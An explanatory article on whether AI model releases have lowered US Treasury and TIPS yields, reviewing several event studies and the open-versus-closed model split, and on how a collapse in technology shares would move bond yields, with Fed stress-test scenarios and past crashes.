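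| 17 after which forecasts moved earlier | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 after which forecasts moved later | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

For all 30 releases together, the evidence is moderate with the narrower windows and weak with the wider ones. Testing two window lengths also makes it more likely that at least one will produce a low p-value by chance. Andrews and Farboodi suggest doubling the smaller p-value to allow for that, which gives 0.078 for all releases under the placebo test and 0.014 for the 17. The finding that would matter most to a long-term investor, that yields stayed down for six weeks, depends on the wider windows.

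### Good and bad news about AI progress

The forecasts come from Metaculus, where more than 1,900 people have predicted when a single AI system will pass a demanding version of the Turing test, show general robotic skills and do well on tests of knowledge. Andrews and Farboodi checked whether the median predicted date moved earlier or later over the 15 trading days on either side of each release. Yields fell clearly only around the 17 releases after which the date moved earlier.

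Finding a significant result in only one group doesn't prove that the groups differ. A more direct test is whether yields fell further when forecasts moved further. With the narrower windows, the rank correlation between the two movements is 0.61 for 10-year TIPS and 0.50 for the 10-year Treasury, and the corrected p-value across all maturities is 0.003. With the wider windows, the correlations are much smaller, and the corrected p-value is 0.441.

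If good news about AI lowers yields, bad news should raise them, but yields didn't rise around the other 13 releases. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that those releases weren't really bad news. Metaculus users' estimate of the probability that someone will build human-level AI before 2040 rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around the 13 releases and 1.3 points around the 17. This evidence is only suggestive, because nearly all of the change came from releases in 2022 and 2023. After that, the probability was above 95% and had little room to rise.

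The fall in yields around the 17 releases holds up in most of the checks that Andrews and Farboodi tried. It is about the same size whichever single date they leave out, including the release of GPT-4, which came four days after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank on March 10, 2023, sent investors into Treasuries. If they leave out two or three dates, yields still fall, but for some combinations the fall is no longer statistically significant. At longer maturities, the fall also remains after they control for economic surprises, the tone of the news and the VIX, a measure of how much investors expect share prices to swing.

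Companies might also time releases around events that move bonds, so Andrews and Farboodi drew placebo dates from Fed meetings, technology conferences, Treasury auctions and the days when the government publishes inflation, jobs and retail sales figures. The fall in long-maturity yields around the 17 releases was unusual compared with all of these sets of dates. Separate estimates for 2022–23, 2024 and 2025 also show yields falling, although each period has few releases. The 2025 result is mildly reassuring because most of that year's releases came after the period covered in the paper's earlier version.

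### What a lower yield would imply about growth

Andrews and Farboodi first interpret the result with a version of the standard saving equation. This version includes expected growth, uncertainty, and the chance that money will stop mattering because AI has either killed everyone or made everything plentiful. A higher chance of either outcome raises real yields.

Lower growth expectations and greater uncertainty affect different parts of the yield curve. For a forward rate covering the years from k to h,

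change in forward rate ≈ γΔμ + Δδ − ½γ²(h − k)Δσ²

where μ is expected yearly consumption growth, δ is the yearly probability that money stops mattering, and σ² measures uncertainty about the long-run growth rate. A change in μ or δ moves all these forward rates by the same amount. Greater uncertainty lowers the rates that reach furthest into the future most, because an error about the growth rate compounds over the years.

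Andrews and Farboodi applied this to real forward rates that start ten years ahead and found almost no tilt, so uncertainty about growth seems to have played little part. But the rates all fell by about 0.098 percentage points more around releases than around other dates. With γ = 2, the average release therefore cut expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year. If growth expectations didn't change, δ must have fallen by 0.098 points instead.

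Multiplying these figures by 30 releases gives 1.47 points of yearly growth or 2.93 points of yearly probability. The second figure would mean that investors initially put the yearly chance of extinction or unlimited abundance at about 3%, unless news on other days kept raising their estimate. The multiplication also counts many days more than once, because 30 windows of 61 trading days add up to 1,830 days and the whole period contains only about 800.

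Even 0.049 points per release is strange, because it would mean that investors cut their growth forecasts after learning that AI was progressing faster than expected. Andrews and Farboodi call their estimates surprisingly large and the model's assumptions implausible. One of those assumptions is that people can insure themselves against every risk, so that national consumption determines the rate on a safe bond.

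A change in δ cannot be the whole explanation for the yield movements. If people expect money to stop mattering, an ordinary Treasury and a TIPS that mature on the same day should lose value in the same proportion, leaving the ratio of their prices unchanged. But at long maturities, ordinary Treasuries rose in price relative to TIPS, which also suggests that investors lowered their long-run inflation forecasts.

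Andrews and Farboodi discuss three alternatives. In Maresca's model, the buyers of safe bonds miss out on the gains from AI. In Caballero's model, rich owners save more. Kung and colleagues argue that growth makes federal debt safer.

### Did newly rich savers buy the bonds?

Higher saving should lower TIPS yields and leave breakeven inflation roughly unchanged. The 17 good-news releases roughly fit this pattern. TIPS yields fell clearly at every maturity, while breakeven inflation rose slightly at short maturities and fell at long ones, and only the change at the longest maturity was even marginally significant. Lower inflation therefore can't explain most of the fall in yields. The rise at short maturities also doesn't fit Warsh's argument well, because if AI were about to make goods cheaper, breakeven inflation should fall first at those maturities.

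Breakeven inflation fell more consistently around the 13 disappointing releases, especially at short maturities. That makes sense if Yellen and Goolsbee are right that enthusiasm for AI raises spending before it raises supply.

Share prices fit the saving argument less well. In Caballero's model, AI lowers rates by making owners richer, so good news about AI should raise share prices as well as bond prices. But the S&P 500 and Nvidia stayed close to their placebo paths, except for brief periods early in the windows.

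Share prices are noisy, so a small rise could go unnoticed. If the S&P 500 moves by about 1% on a typical day, its average change over 30 separate 61-day windows has a standard error of about 1.4%, and somewhat more when the windows overlap. But in Caballero's example, lowering the return by ten basis points takes roughly 8% more wealth, and a gain of that size around each good-news release would be easy to detect. The gains could have gone to unlisted companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, but at the end of 2025, 8% of the S&P 500 was worth several times the two companies combined.

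AI releases seem to affect some companies' shares more than others. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) ranks American companies by how closely their shares had recently moved with AI use. In short windows around 29 releases of leading models, the most exposed companies outperformed the least exposed. The gap was smaller around 36 releases of lesser models. If the market as a whole doesn't rise, the gap reflects a transfer of wealth between shareholders. That could still raise saving if the winners save more than the losers, but both groups are shareholders, so their saving rates probably differ little.

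Workers' fear of losing their jobs is a better candidate explanation, because it doesn't require anyone to become richer. It also fits the fact that real yields fell most at short maturities, since worried workers would start saving straight away, while AI's owners would mostly save out of income they have yet to receive. Andrews and Farboodi's finding that uncertainty mattered little doesn't rule this out, because their calculation concerns uncertainty about national consumption growth more than ten years ahead. National consumption can be quite predictable even when individual workers don't know whether they will have a job next year.

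But if job fears were strong enough to move bond yields, they should also reduce expected consumer spending and hurt the shares of shops, carmakers and banks. Gains for AI companies could hide those losses in the S&P 500. Results by industry would help show whether this happened, but Andrews and Farboodi don't report them.

The evidence for the fiscal explanation is mixed. If it were right, insurance against a US default should have become cheaper. Five-year Treasury yields fell, but the price of five-year credit default swaps, which insure against default, mostly followed its placebo path. Yields on highly rated corporate bonds also fell around the 17 good-news releases, so the cause isn't confined to government debt. The gap between corporate and Treasury yields narrowed slightly, whereas it should have widened if only Treasuries had become safer. However, AI could have made companies safer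 at the same time.

Kung and colleagues could answer that default insurance misses much of the fiscal risk, because a government that borrows in its own currency is more likely to let inflation reduce its debts than to miss a payment. That could explain the fall in ordinary Treasury yields, but not the fall in TIPS yields, because TIPS payments rise with inflation. The convenience yield doesn't explain much either, since Kung and colleagues find that it rose only slightly.

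### Three days instead of sixty-one

Many other things can move bond yields over 12 weeks, so a shorter window is a useful check. Christensen and Rudebusch used three days for each release, from the day before to the day after. They covered 26 dates up to September 2025 and moved Gemini 2.0 Flash from January 2025 to December 2024, when Google first made it available. The 10-year Treasury yield still fell, by an average of 1.3 basis points a day over the 75 trading days in these windows, or about one percentage point in total. The 10-year TIPS yield fell by nearly as much.

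Their four estimates of r* fell by 23 to 35 basis points over the same days, while the 5y5y real forward rate, which includes premiums, fell by about 63 basis points. So roughly half of the fall in the forward rate, or a little less, reflects lower expected short-term rates, the part that higher saving should affect, and the rest reflects lower premiums.

The statistical evidence isn't strong. The fall in the 10-year yield is significant only at the 10% level, and the fall in the 5y5y rate isn't significant even at that level. Christensen and Rudebusch also found that the 10-year yield fell by a total of about 1.35 percentage points in three-day windows around Fed meetings since 2020, while yields rose overall. AI releases therefore aren't the only events around which yields fell against the trend.

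The bond manager PIMCO measured one-day changes and got a larger number. It added up the moves in the 5y5y real forward rate on 43 days when OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI or DeepSeek released an important model. Since January 2023, the rate has fallen by a total of about 100 basis points on those days and risen by about 200 on all other days, for a net rise of about 100.

PIMCO gives no measure of statistical uncertainty, but it can be estimated roughly. If the rate typically moves by six basis points a day, the total change over 43 randomly chosen days has a standard deviation of about 40 basis points. A fall of 100 is two and a half times that, which is unlikely to be luck if PIMCO picked the days without looking at yields. It is harder to explain why PIMCO's 43 days show a larger fall than the San Francisco Fed's 75. The lists of releases and the periods differ, and adding or removing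 a few dates can change totals like these a lot.

Using a Federal Reserve model, PIMCO attributes around half of the fall in long-term yields on release days to a lower term premium. Christensen and Rudebusch's figures imply a similar share. PIMCO favors precautionary saving to explain lower neutral rates, because AI's gains seem likely to go to fewer people than those of the 1990s boom did. It attributes the lower term premium to better public finances. These are reasonable suggestions, but the release-day totals would be the same if investors had bought Treasuries for other reasons.

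Short windows exclude more unrelated news, but they may miss slow reactions. Investors took a week to decide that DeepSeek's R1 model, released on January 20, 2025, was bad for Nvidia, so a three-day window would have missed the fall in Nvidia's shares. Yields fall with windows of one, three, 31 and 61 days, which makes it less likely that the choice of window produced the result, but the choice of models is a bigger problem.

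### Open and closed models

Nearly all the models Andrews and Farboodi study are closed, meaning the company keeps the trained model on its own computers and sells access. Companies such as Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek have released open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) covers 24 closed and 23 open models released between late 2022 and August 2025. Yields fell around the closed releases and rose around the open ones.

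| Change from 15 trading days before release to 15 after | Closed models | Open models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-year Treasury yield | Down 13–18 basis points | Up 11–15 | 27–30 |
| 30-year TIPS yield | Down 7–10 | Up 7–9 | 15–18 |

Across all 47 AI model releases, the effect on Treasury yields is close to zero. An investor who bought long Treasuries before every release would have gained on the closed models and lost about as much on the open ones.

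The gap between the two kinds of release is the most reliable part of this result. Björkegren found that it was unusually large compared with the gaps produced by splitting the same dates at random. The rise around open releases is less certain because it is hard to distinguish from the general trend with five-day windows or after controlling for other news.

Andrews and Farboodi also added 14 release dates from Meta and DeepSeek. Yields still fell around the releases after which forecasts of general AI moved earlier, but the result was less significant. Björkegren used a broader list that also includes Alibaba, Mistral and the open models from Google and OpenAI, and found no meaningful difference in yield movements between releases after which forecasts moved earlier and those after which they moved later. Yield movements also depended little on the model's quality or on whether an open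 model came from China. This weakens Andrews and Farboodi's most striking finding, because it suggests that the link between yields and forecasts depends on which models a study includes.

The split between open and closed models could support the saving argument. A better closed model raises its owner's expected profits, which go to shareholders, who save a lot. A better open model forces AI companies to cut prices and lets thousands of ordinary businesses use the technology, so more of the gain goes to workers and customers, who spend it. Those businesses may also borrow to buy computers and adapt the model. With a better closed model, desired saving therefore rises by more than investment and rates fall, as Caballero expects, whereas a better open model raises rates, as Furman expects.

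If the distribution of profits explained the gap in yields, shares in AI companies should do better around closed releases than around open ones. Shares in Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta did in 2023 and 2024, although many of the differences weren't statistically significant. When Björkegren added the 2025 releases, the differences for Google and Amazon changed sign and the one for the S&P 500 nearly disappeared. Inflation expectations also rose around open releases and fell around closed ones, and they account for nearly half of the gap in 30-year Treasury yields. The distribution of profits doesn't obviously explain this pattern in inflation expectations.

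The open and closed model releases may simply have coincided with different economic news. Björkegren takes this possibility seriously because the two kinds of model use similar technology and the sample is small.

### When technology shares do rise

Model releases are a poor test of what newly rich shareholders do, because the stock market barely moved around them. Earnings announcements are a better test. In a study that Cesa-Bianchi describes, Ostry, Vicquéry and Zaratiegui measured news about the seven largest American technology companies by how much their share prices moved when they reported earnings. Good news raised the S&P 500, the dollar and inflation, while real long-term yields stayed broadly flat.

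Cesa-Bianchi thinks this fits a temporary rise in productivity growth, which leads people to spend early but leaves long-run real rates unchanged. Alternatively, higher expected growth may have pushed real yields up while shareholders' extra saving pushed them down by a similar amount.

In either case, saving by rich shareholders didn't lower real yields within about two weeks of their becoming richer. But earnings only partly reflect AI, and a strong quarter at Apple may have nothing to do with it. Shareholders may also take years to change how much they save, although bond investors would buy sooner if they expected this change.

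### From bond yields to saving

These studies all measure prices, but the saving argument is about how much people save. A fall in yields shows that investors are willing to pay more for Treasuries than before, but it doesn't show whether anyone has saved more, plans to, or has just moved money out of other assets.

Christensen and Rudebusch report that saving rates offer no support for any of the explanations, including higher saving, but an increase of the size needed would be easy to miss. Their r* estimates fell by about 28 basis points on average around AI releases. With the invented slopes used earlier, desired saving would have to rise by 0.56% of GDP to produce that fall. Lower rates would make saving less attractive, so actual saving would rise by only about 0.4% of GDP. National saving often moves by more than that in a year for unrelated reasons. The extra saving might also still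 be years away.

Investors can be wrong about that future saving, too. Share prices in 1999 reflected investors' expectations for the internet, which differed from what companies went on to earn.

Event studies also measure only surprises, because yields move only when a model is better or worse than investors expected. If everyone already expects AI to make the rich richer and lower rates in the 2030s, a new model that confirms this won't move yields, even if the theory is right. A company that steadily releases impressive models could therefore have a large effect on long-term rates that no release-day study would detect. A total of 100 basis points over 43 days isn't an estimate of how much AI has lowered yields, because it leaves out everything investors learned on other days. News about data center borrowing, for example, usually arrives between releases and probably pushes yields up.

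Household data could test the saving argument more directly. Bank records could show whether programmers and lawyers saved more after a big release than nurses and electricians, whose work AI threatens less. Brokerage records could show whether people whose AI shares had risen moved some of the gains into bonds.

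## How a collapse in technology shares would lower Treasury yields: the theory

Slok expects investors to sell shares and buy Treasuries if AI disappoints, but that alone is a weak reason for long-term rates to fall. A crash would also lower them because households that had lost money would spend less, companies would cancel data centers, the Fed would cut its short-term rate, and frightened investors would accept a lower return on safe assets.

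Technology shares could collapse even if AI works. The International Monetary Fund's April 2026 *World Economic Outlook* warned that fiercer competition could lower the profits investors expect from AI even if the productivity gains arrive. The Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, makes the same point in *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S.* Slok treats AI's success and failure as alternatives, but if AI proved very useful and earned thin profits, goods would get cheaper and technology shares would crash at the same time.

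### Every seller needs a buyer

Investors as a group cannot move out of shares and into Treasuries, because nobody can sell a share unless somebody else buys it. Prices adjust instead, until someone is willing to hold every share and every bond. If w is the fraction of their wealth that investors want in shares, and they keep the rest in Treasuries, the two markets balance when

value of shares = value of Treasuries × w/(1 − w)

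Suppose investors own $60 of shares and $30 of Treasuries, so w is two-thirds. Then they become frightened and want only half their wealth in shares. Share prices fall by half, leaving investors with $30 of each, which is the mix they want. Treasury prices haven't changed, and no money has moved from one market to the other.

Long-term yields will fall only if investors prefer long-term Treasuries to short-term lending, the other safe place for their money. The Fed largely controls short-term rates. If three-month Treasury bills pay 4% and seem likely to keep paying it, frightened investors can hold bills. They will pay more for a 10-year note only if bill rates seem likely to fall, or if the note offers something bills lack, such as a price that jumps when shares fall.

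### Shareholders spend less

People who lose money on shares cut their spending. In a 2021 paper, Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, Plamen Nenov and Alp Simsek studied this effect by comparing American counties. When share prices rise nationally, jobs and pay grow faster in counties whose residents own a lot of shares. The extra jobs are in restaurants, shops and other businesses that serve local people, not in factories that sell elsewhere, which suggests that local shareholders' spending creates them. The three economists estimated that each extra dollar of shares raises spending by about three cents a year, and that the effect takes a year or two to build up.

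At three cents per dollar lost, a $20 trillion loss would cut yearly spending by about $600 billion. The table compares this with two lower figures, using a US GDP of about $32 trillion.

| Spending cut per dollar lost | $10 trillion loss | $20 trillion loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cent (Fornaro and Wolf, for capitalists) | $100 billion, 0.3% of GDP | $200 billion, 0.6% |
| 2 cents (EPI) | $200 billion, 0.6% | $400 billion, 1.3% |
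| 3 cents (Chodorow-Reich and colleagues) | $300 billion, 0.9% | $600 billion, 1.9% |

A $20 trillion loss is extreme because it would erase half of the roughly $40 trillion that EPI estimates American households hold in shares. A 50% fall in the Nasdaq would cause a loss that large only if all other shares fell just as far. If half of households' holdings are in technology and fall 50% while the rest fall 20%, households lose $14 trillion and cut spending by $420 billion, at three cents per dollar lost. EPI thinks a $10 trillion loss in a single year would slow growth substantially but probably wouldn't push an otherwise healthy economy into recession.

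A cut in spending is a rise in desired saving, so with the invented slopes used earlier, a cut of 1.9% of GDP lowers r* by about 0.9 percentage points. The first cuts also lead to others, because a waiter who loses shifts when customers cut back spends less too.

### Companies cancel data centers

The IMF (2025) noted that the AI boom could be pushing up the neutral rate by encouraging both investment and consumption. A bust would reverse this. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that US spending on data centers and related infrastructure will exceed $10 trillion over the seven years to 2032, or about 3.6% of GDP a year, according to 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026). If companies canceled a third of that, investment would fall by 1.2% of GDP. EPI suggests that a third or more of the equipment may be imported, so US producers might lose sales worth about 0.8% of GDP, and Asian chipmakers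 the rest. The lost US sales alone would lower the neutral rate by another 0.4 points.

Companies outside the technology industry would also spend less on adopting AI, as the IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update* (2026) points out, and data centers built for customers who never arrived would quickly lose value.

If a crash led technology companies to stop building data centers, they would also stop borrowing to build them, leaving fewer bonds to compete with Treasuries. Karoui's PIMCO article *AI Financing Needs Do Not Override Cyclical Drivers of Yield* reports that hyperscalers sold about $32 billion of 30-year dollar bonds in 2026 through late May. That was more than 30% of all new 30-year bonds from companies with strong credit ratings. Without those bonds, insurers and pension funds that want to lend for 30 years would buy more Treasuries. The effect is probably small, because the federal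 government borrows well over $1 trillion a year. It might also be delayed, since a company with half-finished data centers and a collapsing share price may first have to borrow more.

### The Fed cuts rates

Weaker spending and investment lower long-term yields mainly by leading investors to expect lower short-term rates, which the Fed sets. In *The Economics of the Fed Put* (2021), Anna Cieslak and Annette Vissing-Jorgensen found that falling share prices have predicted Fed rate cuts since the mid-1990s. They also found, from records of Fed meetings, that officials discussing the stock market worried mostly about what a fall would do to household spending, and less often treated it as a sign of where the economy was heading. So if Americans kept spending after a crash in AI shares, the Fed would have much less reason to cut rates.

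The effect on a 10-year yield depends on how long investors expect the lower rate to last:

fall in 10-year yield ≈ cut in short-term rate × years it lasts ÷ 10

Lost wealth and canceled data centers would together lower r* by about 1.3 percentage points. If the Fed lowered its rate by that much for three years, the 10-year yield would fall by only 0.4 points. In a recession the Fed usually cuts further than r* has fallen, to bring back lost jobs. A cut of three points for three years would lower the yield by 0.9 points. Yields would fall as soon as investors expected the cuts, perhaps months before the Fed made them.

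Investors have spent much of 2026 expecting higher rates, and a crash could reverse that expectation. The 10-year yield rose by about 51 basis points between February 27 and late May. Using Christensen and Rudebusch's model, Karoui attributes 38 basis points of the rise to higher expected short-term rates and 13 to a higher term premium.

### Investors pay more for safety

Even if the Fed did nothing, fear could lower the term premium. In the standard theory of asset prices, the extra return investors want on a bond depends on how it behaves when shares fall:

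extra return on bond = β × extra return on shares  
β = stock-bond correlation × (bond volatility ÷ share volatility)

Suppose 10-year notes are half as volatile as shares and the correlation between their returns is −0.3, so β is −0.15. If investors want shares to return 5 percentage points a year more than bills, they accept a return on the note 0.75 points below that on bills, much as homeowners accept a loss on fire insurance in most years. If a crash doubles the extra return they want from shares to 10 points, they accept 1.5 points less from the note than from bills. The note's yield falls by 0.75 points if they expect to want that higher return from shares for ten years, but by only about 0.15 points if they expect to want it for two.

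Fear would raise the convenience yield as well. Arvind Krishnamurthy and Vissing-Jorgensen estimated in 2012 that the convenience yield had lowered Treasury yields by an average of 0.73 percentage points between 1926 and 2008. They found that the gap between corporate and Treasury yields widened when federal debt was small relative to GDP, as it would if investors valued Treasuries more when they were scarce. In a crash, the number of Treasuries stays the same at first, but more people want them.

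A crash can also make safe assets other than Treasuries look risky. In a model by Ricardo Caballero and Emmanuel Farhi, some savers insist on safe assets, which the economy can produce only in limited amounts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that these savers want $30 trillion of safe assets, and that there are $25 trillion of Treasuries and $5 trillion of highly rated company bonds. If $2 trillion of the company bonds come to look unsafe, the remaining $28 trillion of safe assets has to rise in price by about 7%, which lowers Treasury yields by a little over a percentage point.

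That is an upper limit, because some savers would accept slightly less safe assets. Many would also choose Treasury bills over long Treasuries, whose prices can drop. But the example fits an AI crash quite well, because hyperscalers have sold so many highly rated long-term bonds. Caballero and Farhi add that if short-term rates are already near zero, they cannot fall enough to bring demand for safe assets into line with supply. The economy then shrinks, reducing savers' wealth until their demand for safe assets matches the supply.

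| What happens in the crash | Part of the yield that falls | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders spend less | Expected real short rate; expected inflation | Until share prices or incomes recover |
| Companies cancel data centers | Expected real short rate; slightly lower term premium as fewer bonds compete | Until companies find other things to build |
| The Fed cuts its rate | Expected real short rate | As long as the slump |
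| Investors want assets that gain when shares fall | Term premium | As long as the fear |
| Investors want assets they can trust and sell | Yield falls because the convenience yield rises | Often weeks or months |

### Why bonds sometimes fall with shares

In the calculation above, the term premium falls only because the stock-bond correlation is negative. If the correlation were +0.3 rather than −0.3, the same panic would raise the 10-year yield by an equal amount instead of lowering it.

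John Campbell, Carolin Pflueger and Luis Viceira explain in a 2020 paper why the correlation changed sign around 2001. From 1979 until then, inflation tended to be high when the economy was weak. A recession hurt shares, and the inflation that came with it hurt bonds. From 2001 to 2011, the last year in their data, weak economies tended to have low inflation. Bonds gained in bad times, so investors could use them to offset losses on shares.

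Two kinds of news are enough to show how this works. Let u be news about how much people will spend, and v news about inflation that has nothing to do with spending, such as an oil shortage:

share return = a·u − b·v  
change in yield = m·u + n·v

All four coefficients are positive. Strong spending raises both profits and interest rates. Unexpected inflation raises interest rates and hurts shares, partly because the Fed has to respond. If a one-point rise in yield lowers a bond's price by D percent, then

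covariance of shares and bonds = D(b·n·σᵥ² − a·m·σᵤ²)

where σᵤ² and σᵥ² measure how much each kind of news varies. The covariance has the same sign as the correlation. It is negative when most of the news is about spending and positive when most of it is about inflation.

Campbell and colleagues add that the effect is larger because investors become more cautious in recessions. Investors then pay more for bonds if bonds protect them, and less if bonds usually fall with shares.

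A collapse in AI shares would lead investors to expect weaker spending, so bonds should gain even if energy prices have recently made shares and bonds move together. Investors who have watched both fall at once probably demand a higher term premium. If Treasury prices then rose during an AI crash, those investors might decide that bonds offer protection, and the premium could fall by more than if it had started lower.

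### When yields would stay high or rise

Inflation might cause the fall in shares. In one of the IMF's October 2026 scenarios, AI works as hoped but chipmakers can't keep up with demand. By 2028, US inflation is 0.4 percentage points higher than it would otherwise be, and the Fed has raised its rate by about 70 basis points, according to *专访IMF研究部世界经济主管* (葛, 2026). Higher rates would hurt both long Treasuries and technology shares, whose expected profits lie far in the future.

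High inflation could also delay rate cuts after a crash that began with disappointing AI profits. Athanasios Vamvakidis of the IMF said in October that central banks would stay focused on inflation unless the economy suffered a deflationary shock, according to 葛 (2026), in *IMF答一财*. A spending cut of nearly 2% of GDP would probably be such a shock, but officials might wait for it to appear in the data. Lower energy prices would make it easier for them to cut rates, and the October edition of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) assumes that oil will average about $87 a barrel in 2027, down from $96 in 2026.

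Some investors have to sell Treasuries in a crash because they need cash. The IMF is concerned about governments' growing reliance on hedge funds that buy bonds with borrowed money. A fund with $100 million of its own can own $2 billion of Treasuries if its lenders require it to put up 5% of whatever it buys. If volatile markets lead the lenders to require 8%, the fund can own only $1.25 billion and has to sell the other $750 million at once. When many funds do this together, Treasury prices fall when they should be rising. These episodes tend to be short because the Fed can buy the bonds, but an investor who also needs cash that week may not be able to wait for prices to recover.

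Investors might also lose confidence in the United States. The IMF warned in April that a loss of central bank independence could raise inflation expectations. *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (Kurtenbach, 2026) reports that Vamvakidis listed rising bond yields as a risk alongside a fall in AI shares. If yields rose while AI shares fell, investors might prefer gold, German bonds or short-term bills.

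Foreign buyers' returns depend heavily on the dollar. If the yield on a 10-year Treasury note falls from 5% to 4%, the note's price rises by about 8%, but a European investor still loses almost 3% if the dollar falls by 10% against the euro. The IMF expects the dollar to weaken in an AI bust, according to 凤凰网. That would make Treasuries a poor refuge for foreign investors who hadn't insured against currency losses.

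Finally, a crash widens the federal deficit. Investors pay capital gains tax only when they sell at a profit, and they can set this year's losses against gains in later years, so revenue from the tax can stay low long after share prices recover. Companies and laid-off workers pay less tax too, and more people claim unemployment benefits.

If all this adds 2% of GDP to the deficit for three years, the government will owe an extra 6% of GDP. Thomas Laubach, a Fed economist, estimated in 2009 that each percentage-point increase in the expected ratio of debt to GDP raises long-term rates by three to four basis points, so the extra debt would raise yields by roughly 20 basis points. That would cancel about half of the 40-basis-point fall in the mild example above, but a much smaller share of the fall in a severe recession. The effect could be larger if investors already doubted the government's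 finances.

### Official crash scenarios

Every year the Federal Reserve tests whether large banks could survive a severe recession. Its *2026 Stress Test Scenarios* describes a sudden loss of appetite for risk, with no specific cause, in which American shares lose 58% of their value within three quarters. That makes it a reasonable stand-in for Slok's crash, though it is more severe, because the whole market falls more than Slok expects the Nasdaq alone to fall.

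| | End of 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 | Q4 2026 | Q1 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices, change since end of 2025 | – | −39% | −49% | −58% | −54% | −18% |
| Unemployment rate | 4.5% | 5.9% | 7.2% | 8.2% | 9.0% | 8.0% |
| Inflation | 2.8% | 2.5% | 1.8% | 1.1% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| 3-month Treasury bill | 3.7% | 2.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10-year Treasury | 4.1% | 3.1% | 2.7% | 2.4% | 2.3% | 2.7% |
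| BBB company bonds | 5.1% | 7.5% | 8.2% | 8.1% | 7.9% | 4.5% |

The 10-year Treasury yield falls by 1.8 percentage points in a year, with more than half of the fall in the first quarter. But borrowing becomes more expensive for companies. Yields on BBB bonds, which have the lowest investment-grade rating, rise by three points. The mortgage rate falls by only half a point in the first year.

The Fed doesn't say how much of the fall in the 10-year yield comes from expected short-term rates and how much from lower premiums, but the bill rate allows a rough estimate. In the crash scenario, bills pay 0.1% at the end of 2026, compared with about 3.1% in the Fed's normal scenario, and they still pay 0.1% when the crash scenario ends in early 2029. If investors at the end of 2026 expect that 3-point gap to last two and a half years, the 10-year yield falls by 0.75 points. If they also expect the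 bill rate to climb back gradually over the following five years, the yield falls by another 0.75 points. Expected short-term rates therefore account for 0.75 to 1.5 points of the fall, and lower premiums account for the remaining 0.3 to 1.05.

The same drop from the December 4 level of 5.02% would bring the 10-year yield to about 3.2%, well below its low for 2026. That would count as "a lot lower," but in the Fed's scenario unemployment also peaks at 10% and inflation is near 1%.

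The scenario is also weak evidence for the theory, because the Fed chose the path of long-term yields in the first year rather than deriving it from a model. It considered how yields moved in recent recessions, especially that of 2007–09. In the previous year's scenario, shares fell less (50%), but the 10-year yield fell 3.3 percentage points to 1.0%, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). GDP fell 7.8% in that scenario and 4.6% in the new one, so the size of the recession seems to matter more for yields than the size of the crash.

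The IMF's scenario is much milder and deals specifically with AI. In it, the expected productivity gains don't arrive on time, American shares fall by 20%, and borrowing becomes harder. 葛 reports that in this scenario, GDP in 2028 is 1.8% lower in the United States and 1.1% lower worldwide than it would otherwise be. The IMF does not say how likely this is.

A 20% fall would cost American households about $8 trillion. If they cut spending by three cents for each dollar lost, they would spend $240 billion less, or 0.75% of GDP. More than half of the lost output must therefore have other causes, such as canceled investment, tighter credit and the knock-on effects of lower spending.

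The fall in GDP gives a rough idea of what would happen to yields. Under common versions of the Taylor rule, a formula for setting interest rates, the central bank cuts rates by half a point to a full point for each 1% by which output falls short of its potential. A shortfall of 1.8% would mean a cut of 0.9 to 1.8 points. If the cut lasted three years, the 10-year yield would fall by about 0.3 to 0.5 points, before any change in premiums. That would barely return the yield to its level when Slok made the forecast.

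Premiums could make the fall larger or smaller. Deniz Igan, who heads the IMF's work on the world economy, told 葛 that tighter conditions in the stock market could spread to government bonds, which would raise yields in the countries affected. The dollar weakens in the IMF's scenario but rises by about 15% against the euro and the pound in the Fed's, as it would if foreign investors were rushing to buy Treasuries.

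## What Treasury yields did in past stock market crashes

The 10-year Treasury yield fell in three of the six stock market declines in the table and rose in two. In the sixth, in early 2020, it fell by a percentage point and then jumped. Most of the yields come from FRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity*, which the St. Louis Fed publishes for both ordinary and inflation-protected bonds. The yields are monthly averages for the three longest episodes and daily or weekly figures for the others. Inflation is the rise in consumer prices over the previous 12 months.

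| Episode | Fall in shares | 10-year yield | 10-year TIPS yield | Inflation at the start | Fed's response | How long the move in yields lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1987 | S&P 500: 20% in a day | 10.2% to 8.9% | No TIPS yet | 4.4% | Supplied cash; let its rate fall by almost a point | Low in February 1988; above 9% by May |
| 2000–03 | Nasdaq: 78%; S&P 500: 49% | 6.3% to 3.3% | About 4.3% to 1.7% | 3.8% | Cut from 6.5% to 1% | Fell for over three years; never back above 6% |
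| 2007–09 | S&P 500: 57% | 4.5% to 2.4% | 2.2% to 2.2% | 3.5% | Cut from 5.25% to near zero; bought bonds | Fell for 14 months; 3.7% six months later |
| February–March 2020 | S&P 500: 34% | 1.6% to 0.5%, then 1.2% | Fell, then jumped above zero | 2.3% | Cut to near zero; bought $1 trillion of Treasuries | Down over three weeks, up over the next nine days, then below 1% until 2021 |
| 2022 | S&P 500: 25%; Nasdaq: 36% | 1.5% to 4.0% | −1.0% to 1.6% | 7.0% | Raised from near zero to above 4% | Not reversed |
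| April 2025 | S&P 500: 12% in four days | 4.0% to 4.5% | Up by about as much | 2.4% | Left its rate alone | Mostly gone by the end of the month |

### The 1987 crash

The months before the 1987 crash looked a lot like late 2026. Higher energy prices had pushed up inflation, long-term yields had climbed quickly, and in September the Fed had raised the rate it charges banks for loans, according to the Federal Reserve's annual report for that year. Investors still bought Treasuries when shares collapsed.

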